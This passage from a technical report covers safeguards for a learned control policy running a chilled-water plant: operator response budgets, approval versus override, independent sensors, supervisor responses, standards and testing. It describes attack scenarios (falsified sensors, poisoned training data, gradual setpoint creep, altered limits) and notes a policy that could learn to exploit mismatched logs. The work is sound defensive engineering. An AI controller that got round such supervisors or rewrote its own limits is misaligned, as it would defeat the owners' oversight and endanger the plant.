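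How much the operator's skill matters depends on what takes over from the policy. In the example plant, the operator flips one switch and the rule-based controller runs the chillers. At Yokkaichi, conventional control had never managed the column well, so stopping the policy probably means that operators go back to adjusting valves by hand, which the policy has done for more than four years. Control Global's account mentions no practice runs.

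### What Google and the BCOOLER trial documented

Gamble and Gao write that Google's operators can leave AI control at any time, and Luo and colleagues specify who could turn BCOOLER off and on. Neither account includes a response time, a count of manual exits, or the number of people on duty at night.

Luo and colleagues report some of the plant timings needed for the time budget. A change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, though the plant may need up to two hours to settle after a changeover. The trial is weak evidence of how soon ordinary staff would have noticed a fault, because the project team caught some sensor faults only by watching closely, and developers running an experiment pay much closer attention than a night operator looking after a whole campus.

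An owner may be able to find these times in logs, without an experiment. According to *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), control systems already log manual interventions, but companies rarely analyse them. The time between an alarm and the operator's first command is a usable estimate of detection plus diagnosis time, at least for faults that raise an alarm.

### Experiments with people supervising a plant

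Amazu and colleagues ran the most relevant recent experiment, with 92 participants on the formaldehyde simulator. Most were chemical engineering students, and the mean age was 25. The first of four groups had no support, the second had prioritised alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had an AI system that detected the fault early and listed the recovery steps. All participants faced the same three faults, including a reactor fault that set off a flood of alarms. The table shows the significant differences as each form of support was added, for the 87 participants in the analysis.

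| Support added | Tank pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Reactor cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised alarms | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer reactors reached the critical temperature alarm, but settings were less accurate |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response | More even performance | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI advice | Faster reaction and recovery | Faster reaction and recovery, better outcomes | More alarms acknowledged |

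AI advice shortened the human part of the time budget for the two simpler faults, and the effects were strong. In the reactor fault, where time was short and the screen was crowded, it produced no significant improvement in reaction time, accuracy or outcome. The groups had only 21 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The advantage of prioritised alarms in the reactor fault is less certain than the table suggests, because Amazu and colleagues made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance at the 5 percent level.

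The participants knew they were in an experiment, and each fault began a minute after the start. A night operator who has watched a policy behave well for a year would probably take longer to notice a fault. The faults in the experiment also triggered alarms, whereas a falsified main sensor in the example plant triggers none. The reaction times are therefore best read as a lower bound.

Other simulator studies agree that support helps performance but disagree about its drawbacks. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator to test advice that came partly from reinforcement learning. Performance improved and workload fell, but operators' awareness of the plant's state could decline as they came to depend on the advice. Tao found the same pattern with nuclear emergency procedures at three levels of automation, from paper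 to computer-based.

Researchers disagree about whether lower awareness leads to worse handling of failures. One influential model predicts that as a system automates more, people do better in routine work but worse when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested this with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. The result carries weight because the participants resembled real control-room staff far more closely than students do, but it does not settle the question for a campus chiller plant, whose operator may have other duties and much less training than a nuclear crew.

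Researchers can also predict how long routine steps take operators. *ATIM* (2026) models the time people need to read a procedure, find a value on a digital nuclear control panel and compare the two. Such predictions help estimate $t_{\text{act}}$, as well as diagnosis time when a written procedure covers the fault. A plausible false reading is harder to diagnose because the procedure's comparison gives a normal result.

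### The dispute over human approval

An operator who approves each setpoint before it takes effect has a different amount of time to act than one who can only stop the policy afterwards. In December 2025, CISA and eight other national agencies issued voluntary guidance advising owners to limit active AI control of industrial systems "without a human in the loop", citing safety and delays in the AI's response. They urge caution with AI that directly influences control because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They also expect people to supply context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies.

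The warning about escalation is sound, and the example plant's 2.5 minutes illustrate it. It is also a reason against using an override as the main safeguard. Requiring approval avoids the problem because detection and diagnosis happen before the command reaches the plant. The agencies support their position with reasoning, not measurements of how many bad commands approvers catch.

Google moved from recommendations to direct control because its operators found that vetting and carrying out each action took too much effort. At a minute each, approving 288 decisions a day would take an operator nearly five hours.

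Google's experience is good evidence about workload, but it does not show whether approval improved safety, because Gamble and Gao do not report how many bad recommendations the operators rejected. The operators also had two tasks, judging each recommendation and carrying it out by hand. Software could apply a setting as soon as an operator accepts it, leaving the operator only the judgement.

The Yokkaichi plant used approval as a stage before direct control, and an ENEOS manager credits the six-month review with reducing risk and helping operators understand the model. That supports requiring approval during commissioning, when nobody yet knows how the policy behaves. The years of direct control since then show that the plant did not need approval for normal operation, but they do not show how the operators would have coped with an attack.

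Approval can fail because an approver who sees the falsified reading will tend to approve the setpoint that follows from it, and after months of sound proposals may approve almost anything. Waiting for approval also keeps the old settings in force, which is unsafe command U-10 if the load is rising. Still, an approver who saw a proposed chiller setpoint of 47 °F beside a main reading of 45 °F would have reason to ask about the gap. In the trial, the gap came from poor calibration, which was worth knowing about.

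Requiring operator approval makes the most sense for commands that are rare, slow to show their effects and hard to reverse. Stopping a chiller is the clearest example, because the two-hour rule can block a restart. With three chillers, each able to switch once every two hours, the policy can order at most 18 stops a day. An operator could compare each stop with the afternoon's forecast load, and a ten-minute delay wastes only energy. If the operator had to approve all 288 daily decisions, most of their attention would go to changes that the next decision can undo.

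When a hazard can develop faster than a person can react, some designers have the system respond automatically and involve the operator afterwards. In the reactor-control design described in *GURU* (2026), a learned layer proposes actions. If a proposed action breaks a hard limit, or the plant leaves its safe envelope, a conventional protective system takes over and alerts the operator. The operator does not have to react in time to stop the hazard, but does have to find out why the protective system acted before switching the learned layer back on. *GURU* also notes that the US nuclear regulator's licensing framework for microreactors, proposed in May 2026, anticipates autonomous operation.

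## Choosing safeguards and testing them

The operator of the example plant has two and a half minutes to act, which is too short for the operator to be the main protection against warm water. The plant needs safeguards that work without an operator, and the loss scenarios show where to put them. For each scenario, the analyst writes a requirement, chooses equipment or a procedure to meet it, and works out how much that safeguard costs and how to test it.

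### Requirements that a test can fail

A useful requirement specifies a controller, a condition and a measurable result. "The supervisor must be robust to false readings" does not, so no test could show that the plant violates it. A better version is "The supervisor must hand back control within six minutes of the supply water passing 45 °F, even if every reading on the building's network is false." A technician can test that, and it rules out relying on a second sensor on the same network, since that sensor's readings could also be false.

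| Loss scenario | Safeguard | Cost | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main sensor reads 2 °F low, and every controller relies on it | A second supply sensor, wired directly to the supervisor, that the policy does not read | Sensor, cable and regular calibration; needless handbacks if it drifts high | Shift the main reading by 2 °F and time the handback |
| Someone loosens the supervisor's limits or falsifies both sensors | A range limit of 47 °F in each chiller's own controller | Savings on days when warmer water is safe | Send 52 °F over the network and read the chiller's setpoint |
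| The setpoint creeps up in small permitted steps | A limit on the rise from day to day | Slow return to warm water after a long hot spell | Replay a series of 0.5 °F steps |
| Someone changes a limit, a unit or a sensor assignment | A limits file that takes effect only with two people's digital signatures | Slower repairs when a limit blocks normal running | Load an unsigned file, then imitate 46 °F at the sensor's terminals |
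| An intruder enters through the vendor's cloud | A policy that runs at the plant, with one-way data export | A local server and slower help from the vendor | Try to open a connection from the vendor's side |
| False readings enter the training data | A gate that holds back a new model until it passes extra tests | Slower adaptation to real changes | Shift one day of a copied data set by 2 °F and retrain |
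| Someone alters the fallback program, or nobody maintains it | A monthly day under the fallback, and a comparison with a stored copy | The policy's savings on those days | Hand back on a warm afternoon with a technician present |
| The policy combines 44 °F water with low pump pressure | A minimum-flow rule in the supervisor | More pump energy, and reliance on a load reading | Propose 44 °F with 12.5 psi at high load |

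A separate sensor for the supervisor is the most valuable safeguard, since water can stay warm unnoticed only while all four controllers share one false reading. The sensor should stay out of the policy's 50 inputs because a policy can learn a sensor's errors, as one did in the trial by Luo and colleagues. The drawback is that drift in the new sensor can cause needless handbacks. If it reads 1.5 °F high, the supervisor takes control away from a policy running at 44 °F every time someone restarts it. An alarm that sounds when the two sensors differ by more than 1 °F for an hour would bring a technician before these handbacks become routine.

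Software alone can also check sensor data against physical laws. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence that keeps changing a control system's configuration so that intruders cannot rely on what they have learned. To detect poisoned data, it compares sensor readings with a digital twin (a simulation kept up to date with plant data) and with a mass balance. One rule fires when the twin and the sensors agree but the balance does not close. Another fires when the twin and the sensors suddenly diverge while the balance still closes.

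A chilled-water plant can use a heat balance in the same way, because its condenser water carries away the heat from the buildings plus the heat from the compressors' electricity. Suppose 1,000 gallons a minute return at 56 °F, the true supply temperature is 47 °F and the compressors draw 225 kW, or 64 tons. The buildings then receive 375 tons of cooling, and the condenser water carries 439 tons. If the main supply sensor reads 45 °F, the cooling appears to be 458 tons, so the condenser water should carry 522 tons, 83 more than it does. That gap is large enough to notice even with mediocre flow meters, but someone who can also falsify the condenser readings can hide it.

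A range limit in a chiller's controller gives little protection if an attacker can change it over the network. The drive that Khan and Madnick studied had this weakness because it accepted new speed settings remotely. Changing the chillers' limits should require a person at the machine.

Koelemij warns of setpoint movements that are individually plausible but together erode the plant's margin. A limit on cumulative change addresses this. Suppose no chiller setpoint may exceed its highest value of the previous seven days by more than 0.5 °F. Going from 45 to 52 °F then takes 14 days instead of 70 minutes, which leaves time for a weekly sensor check. But after a long hot spell at 42 °F, the policy also needs six days to return to 45 °F. The supervisor has to store past setpoints where the policy's software cannot write.

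A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but two people can still sign 54 where they meant 45. The test therefore also simulates 46 °F at the sensor's terminals. The handback will not occur if the limit was entered as 54, if the supervisor compares Celsius with Fahrenheit, or if it reads the wrong sensor.

Before each deployment, Luo and colleagues tested the model's predicted changes, so a constant false offset could pass. The owner can also run the old and new models on the previous day's 288 snapshots and require a person's approval if the new one would raise the average chiller setpoint by more than 0.5 °F. An attacker could raise it by less than that every night, so the owner should also compare the new model with one from a month ago whose training data someone has checked.

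If the policy saves 9 to 13 percent, running the fallback program instead for one day a month reduces the average saving by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

### What a lower range limit costs

When the main sensor reads low, the chillers' maximum setpoint, 52 °F in the trial, limits how warm the water can get. The table shows the effect of lowering this maximum, assuming the chillers' own sensors are accurate during the attack.

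| Top of the range | Warmest water behind a 45 °F reading | Hidden error | What the policy gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 °F | 52 °F | 7 °F | Nothing |
| 47 °F | 47 °F | 2 °F | Water above 47 °F on days when it is safe |
| 45 °F | 45 °F | 0 °F | Water above 45 °F, and up to 2 °F of correction when the chillers' sensors read high |

At 47 °F, the plant still delivers 375 tons to the buildings in the earlier example, compared with 167 tons at 52 °F. The lower range therefore limits the damage if the second sensor also fails, but it does not replace that sensor, because 47 °F water exceeds the 45 °F limit.

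As long as the measured limit stays at 45 °F all year, capping the range at 47 °F gives up almost nothing, because a policy with accurate readings would not make warmer water anyway. The cap matters more if the measured limit loosens in mild weather, as one of the trial's limits could. An owner who moved the server room onto its own chiller might adopt such a rule for the rest of the campus, and the lower cap could then remove up to 5 °F of usable range.

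A rough estimate is possible. Engineers commonly assume that a chiller uses 1 to 2 percent less power for each degree Fahrenheit of warmer water. At 1.5 percent, 5 °F is worth 7.5 percent of chiller power. If mild days account for a quarter of the plant's yearly energy and chillers use 60 percent of the energy on those days, the loss is

$$0.075\times0.60\times0.25\approx1.1\ \text{percent}$$

of the yearly total. That is about a tenth of what the policy saved in the trial. These shares are invented, and the answer could differ a lot between plants.

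Free cooling could make the cost much larger. At one trial site, the policy had a separate setting for the water temperature in free cooling, with a range of 42 to 52 °F. If the owner lowers only the chillers' range, that setting still allows 52 °F. If the owner lowers both, the plant has to start its compressors earlier in spring, when outside air could still have made 50 °F water without them.

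At other plants, an upper limit on water temperature may cause almost no loss of efficiency. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, trained policies on a digital twin of a real data center. The best policy consistently chose colder chilled water than the rule-based baseline. The chillers used more power, but the pumps and fans used less, and total power use fell by 4.09 percent on the twin. An upper limit would hardly have affected that policy.

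For the example plant, 47 °F is the sensible choice. If the owner later wants warmer water in winter, an engineer can raise the range by hand in autumn and lower it in spring, signing each change. This keeps most of the savings and, unlike a limit that follows the outdoor temperature, does not depend on a sensor that someone could falsify.

### Reject, project or hand back

A supervisor that finds a bad setpoint can reject it, replace it with a permitted one or hand control back. Replacement usually means projection, the method of the aircraft filter that Hobbs and colleagues studied, in which the supervisor picks the permitted set of settings closest to the proposed set $a$. For a single limit of the form $b\cdot a\le c$, *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) gives the answer in closed form:

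$$a^{*}=a-\frac{\max(0,\;b\cdot a-c)}{\lVert b\rVert^{2}}\,b .$$

If the proposal obeys the limit, the correction is zero. Otherwise the formula moves the proposal straight back to the boundary.

The weakness is that the "closest" safe action depends on the units used. On the example plant's hot afternoon, the buildings need 500 tons of cooling, and 44 °F water at 20 psi provides just enough. Near that point, raising the water temperature by 1 °F cancels the cooling gained from 3.3 psi of extra pump pressure, so a linear approximation of the rule is $T-0.3p\le38$, with $T$ in °F and $p$ in psi. The policy proposes 44 °F at 12.5 psi, which breaks the rule. Projection changes this to 41.9 °F at 13.1 psi. If the programmer had stored pressure in bar, the same formula would give 43.9 °F at 19.6 psi.

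The choice of pressure unit alone determines whether the supervisor makes the water colder or speeds up the pumps. The bar version delivers the 500 tons, but the psi version delivers about 475 because the linear approximation is accurate only near the point where it was fitted. Designers therefore have to choose the scaling deliberately and check the projected settings against the full formula.

The closed form also divides by $\lVert b\rVert^2$, which measures how strongly the settings affect the limited quantity. When every chiller runs at full capacity, a lower setpoint no longer cools the water, so $b$ shrinks towards zero and the formula gives a very large correction, even though no setpoint within the range can help.

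Projection also depends on accurate readings, because in most such designs, including the one in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), the safe set varies with the system's state.

| Response | What the plant does next | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the whole set | Keeps the last accepted settings | Settings grow stale as the load rises, and anyone who can trigger rejections can freeze the plant |
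| Project to the nearest permitted set | Runs at the edge of the limits | An intruder gets the worst permitted values for as long as nobody looks, sometimes in combinations that nobody has checked |
| Hand back | Runs on the rule-based controller | An intruder chooses when the fallback takes over, and may have altered it beforehand |

Rejecting an action is harmless in some systems. *BALLAST* keeps the current configuration when its shield rejects an action, so the only loss is one chance to change it. Holding the current settings does more harm in a cooling plant, because they become outdated as conditions change.

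The example plant should start with rejection and switch to handback after two rejections in a row, if the rule-based controller is ready. An intruder in the policy's software who proposes 60 °F every five minutes then loses control within ten minutes. With projection, the same intruder would keep the water at 47 °F indefinitely. Projection is better suited to small overshoots of a single setting, and the supervisor should count corrections and raise an alarm when they become frequent.

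However the safety layer responds, the training data must record the settings that reached the equipment. If the log pairs the policy's proposed 52 °F setpoint with the 47 °F water that resulted from projection, the networks learn that a 52 °F setpoint produces 47 °F water. If someone later removes the range limit, the policy will already have been trained to exploit this mismatch.

### The agencies' advice and the standards

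In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies advise plants to push data out to AI systems without giving them persistent access to the control network, and to use one-way transfers and audited staging areas where data cross into business networks. They also recommend that logs record the AI under its own identity, distinct from those of people and other machines, that contracts let the operator disable AI features, and that incident plans explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They advise owners to ask whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor.

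One-way export is incompatible with cloud control, because the policy's 12 settings have to come back into the plant. It suits a plant that runs the policy on site and exports data for the vendor to use in training. New models can then arrive as signed files that an engineer tests and installs, perhaps weekly instead of daily. An owner who insists on cloud control needs an inbound channel that accepts only the 12 numbers.

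CISA also suggests that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. This advice is risky for a plant whose readings may be falsified slowly, because the detector may learn to treat the falsified readings as normal. Anomaly detection is better used alongside fixed limits than in place of them.

IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, requires the ordinary control system to be independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. Owners must assess the safety system's security risks. They may modify the safety system only under a procedure that requires each change to be analysed for its effect on safety and authorised beforehand.

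IEC 62443, the series of standards on industrial control system security, calls for dividing a plant into zones and controlling the links between them. Safety-related equipment belongs in a zone that is physically or logically separate from other equipment. If the owner cannot separate them, the combined zone counts as safety-related. Systems must be able to detect and record unauthorised changes to software and stored data. At the highest of the four security levels, they must also support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process.

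IEC 61511 does not apply to the example plant, which has no safety instrumented system, but the zone rule still helps in comparing costs. If the owner treats the supervisor as safety-related and leaves it inside the building management system, that entire system needs the stricter treatment. A small dedicated controller for the supervisor, with its own sensor, may well be cheaper.

Standards for AI in functional safety are still new. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers three arrangements: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. The example plant uses the second arrangement.

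A more detailed series, TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, its scope includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. The draft of the series' third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A reviewer can draw questions from the drafts but cannot yet certify a plant against them.

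### Protective functions outside the AI's reach

Koelemij takes the strictest form of the process-safety view, that AI must be unable to change protective functions. AI may still optimise, advise and coordinate, as long as its authority is bounded, monitored, validated and open to override. Protection layers should be deterministic and independently validated. Koelemij argues that risk comes from what a system is allowed to change, however capable it is, and that a process has to stay safe when its controller is wrong or compromised.

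Owners object that strict limits remove much of the benefit, and the trial partly supports them. The team had to relax several limits that were too tight, and savings were largest when the policy had the most freedom.

The objection is a valid argument against narrow limits, but it has little bearing on who may change them. In the trial, people edited the limits and the policy still saved energy, so forbidding a policy to alter its own supervisor has almost no downside. How tight the limits should be is a separate decision, and the range limit shows that an owner can estimate the cost of each one. If a policy can save energy only by rewriting its limits, a limit is probably badly written, and an engineer should correct it.

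The strict view is harder to apply to the fallback, a rule-based controller that is part of the protection but needs tuning as chillers age. A learned model may be the best guide to the right thresholds, so a reasonable compromise is to let the model recommend new ones and have an engineer test and sign them.

### Testing from the model to the live plant

CISA recommends starting with quick, low-fidelity tests, then moving to realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop, and only then to production. For a learned setpoint controller, the sequence has five stages, and each can find faults that the earlier ones miss.

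Unit tests of the model's predictions come first because they are cheap. Luo and colleagues compared predicted changes with expected ones. At a load of about 200 tons, for example, two chillers use more power than one, while at 800 tons they use less. The team combined the results into one score, the average over all relationships $r$ and data points $d$:

$$\text{score}=E_r\!\left[E_d\,\frac{|\text{pred}_{d,r}-\text{actual}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right].$$

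An ordinary measure of prediction error sometimes got worse as this score improved. The team accepted that, since a model that ignores the settings can still predict well from logs in which the settings rarely change. But the score is an average, so it can hide one dangerous error. If 29 relationships have an error of 0.1 and the effect of chiller setpoints on water temperature has an error of 2, the score is only 0.16. Relationships that bear on a hazard therefore need their own pass thresholds. The security tests at this stage shift each input by a plausible amount and record how far the chosen setpoints move.

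A digital twin then shows how errors develop over hours. Zhang and colleagues calibrated theirs to an average error of 1.58 percent for cooling load and 1.11 percent for chiller power. That is accurate enough to rehearse a six-hour falsification at small cost, although errors measured in normal operation are a weaker guide to the twin's accuracy when the plant is in trouble. In their framework, the twin also checks each proposed action, and an expert can review the result before the action takes effect.

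The digital twin is a weaker safeguard against false data than against bad policies. It keeps adjusting its parameters to match the plant's measurements, so if a sensor reads 2 °F low for weeks, the twin's predictions will drift toward the false readings. Testers should keep a frozen copy of the twin, calibrated just after the sensors were checked.

Few owners can build such a twin from scratch. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides an open test bench based on a model of the liquid cooling at Frontier, a supercomputer with 25 cooling distribution units at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It accepts both learned and rule-based controllers. Research groups could use it to compare defences under the same falsified readings, but an owner still needs a model of their own plant to set its limits.

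Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real supervisor, or an identical spare, to a simulated plant. It finds faults in units, sensor assignments, timing and switching that a pure simulation usually misses because those details are correct by assumption. Testers can cut the network during a handback, restart the supervisor or send a setpoint after the switch has moved. CISA notes that virtual controllers speed up the work when physical effects don't need modelling.

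The number of trials matters here. If a safeguard passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Twelve monthly drills on the live plant leave $p$ at 22 percent, while 300 automated bench trials reduce it to 1 percent. An attacker chooses conditions deliberately, so the bench trials should concentrate on hot afternoons, mode changes and periods just after a chiller stop.

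In shadow running, the policy reads live plant data and computes setpoints that are never applied. The team can compare these setpoints with those of the rule-based controller and see how often the supervisor would have rejected them. However, shadow running does not test the feedback loop that makes a false sensor reading dangerous, because the policy's setpoints never affect the water.

Giving the policy limited control lets engineers test the safeguards under conditions that the owner can survive. The policy might begin with one chiller in mild weather while spare capacity is running. The drill for a falsified main sensor should be harmless even if every safeguard fails. Engineers first lower the limit on supply water from 45 to 42 °F in both the policy and the supervisor, and cap the chillers at 44 °F. They then shift the main reading down by 2 °F. The policy can raise the true temperature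 to 44 °F at most, which the server room tolerates indefinitely. The supervisor passes the drill if its own sensor triggers a handback about five minutes after the water rises above 42 °F.

Some drills should come without warning to the operator on duty, because an announced drill only tests how a prepared operator responds. A shift supervisor should know about the drill in advance. The record should show when the operator noticed the problem, what alerted them and whether the policy stayed off afterwards. Someone must also delete the drill's readings from the training data, because training on them would poison the policy.

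### Adversarial training and shields

In *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to land a simulated spacecraft while an attacker with full knowledge of the policy altered its engine commands. A policy trained without attacks scored 2.21 on average in normal running and 0.74 under attack, where a score below 1 meant the craft crashed or flew out of the frame. The policy trained under attack scored 2.21 in normal running and 2.39 under attack. When the attack in training was spread across both engine commands, the resulting policy scored only 1.74 in normal running.

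The attacker changed commands, and training and testing used the same kind of attack. Similar training would probably teach a cooling policy to keep further from its limits, using somewhat more energy. It could not teach the policy to distinguish a steady 2 °F offset from a slightly colder plant, because the two look identical to the policy.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, left the policy unchanged and added a shield around it. A trained detector classified each state as safe or unsafe, and a second learned policy took over in the unsafe ones. Across 20 controllers for simulated robots, vehicles and aircraft, the defence succeeded in 82.6 to 100 percent of cases. The disturbances changed the machine's actual state, as a bump or a gust would, and the detector received that state accurately. The study is good evidence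 that a shield can protect a policy from unfamiliar conditions, but only weak evidence about falsified sensors. Both parts of the shield were learned, so neither gave a guarantee.

Later work has moved towards filters with explicit mathematical conditions, such as the projections described above and the secure filters that Tan, Ong and colleagues tested in simulation. *GUARDIAN* (2026) handles controllers whose readings come through a neural network that an attacker can fool. It computes a set that contains every possible true state for a known attack strength, then finds the safest command for the whole set. The guarantee holds only if the attack is no stronger than assumed. A filter for the example plant that allows for errors of 2 °F gives no guarantee against a sensor that reads 7 °F low. The owner therefore needs a basis for the bound, and a physical argument, such as the chillers' range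 limit, is better than a guess about the attacker.

*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* addresses how to keep a shield valid while the system it protects changes, a problem the older studies avoided. Cooling plants need this because a shield built for clean chillers overestimates the capacity of dirty ones. For now, the simplest answer is to repeat the capacity tests every season and update the shield's numbers through a signed change.

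### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer who did not take part in the analysis should be able to find each of the following in it. A missing item is a reason to send the analysis back.

1. The losses, with a list of what the owner chose to leave out, such as wasted energy.
2. A boundary that includes the vendors, the cloud link, the retraining process and everyone who can edit a limit.
3. A control structure that shows each shared sensor once, with arrows to every controller that relies on it and the greatest age at which each reading remains in use.
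4. Unsafe commands for the supervisor and the operator as well as the policy, including combinations of settings that each pass their own check.
5. For every unsafe command, at least one scenario with a falsified input and one with an altered supervisor, or a reason why none applies. Each scenario states what a person would have to change, and from where.
6. For every limit, the sensor and unit it depends on, the people who can change it and the date of the last change.
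7. The worst true condition that could persist while every screen looks normal, as a number. For the example plant with a 47 °F range limit and one shared sensor, that is 2 °F above the limit.
8. A time budget for each fast hazard, with measured times for detection, diagnosis, action and the plant's response where they exist, and a mark against every estimate.
9. A cost, a test and a pass mark for each safeguard, with the date and result of the last test.
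10. Evidence that no safeguard shares a sensor, server or login with the thing it protects against.
11. A successful handback at high load within the past season.
12. Drill records that include missed detections and needless handbacks.
13. The scenarios that the owner accepts without a safeguard, and the name of the person who accepted them.
14. The changes that reopen the analysis, such as a new model design, a recalibrated sensor, a new vendor or a server room with less tolerance for warm water.
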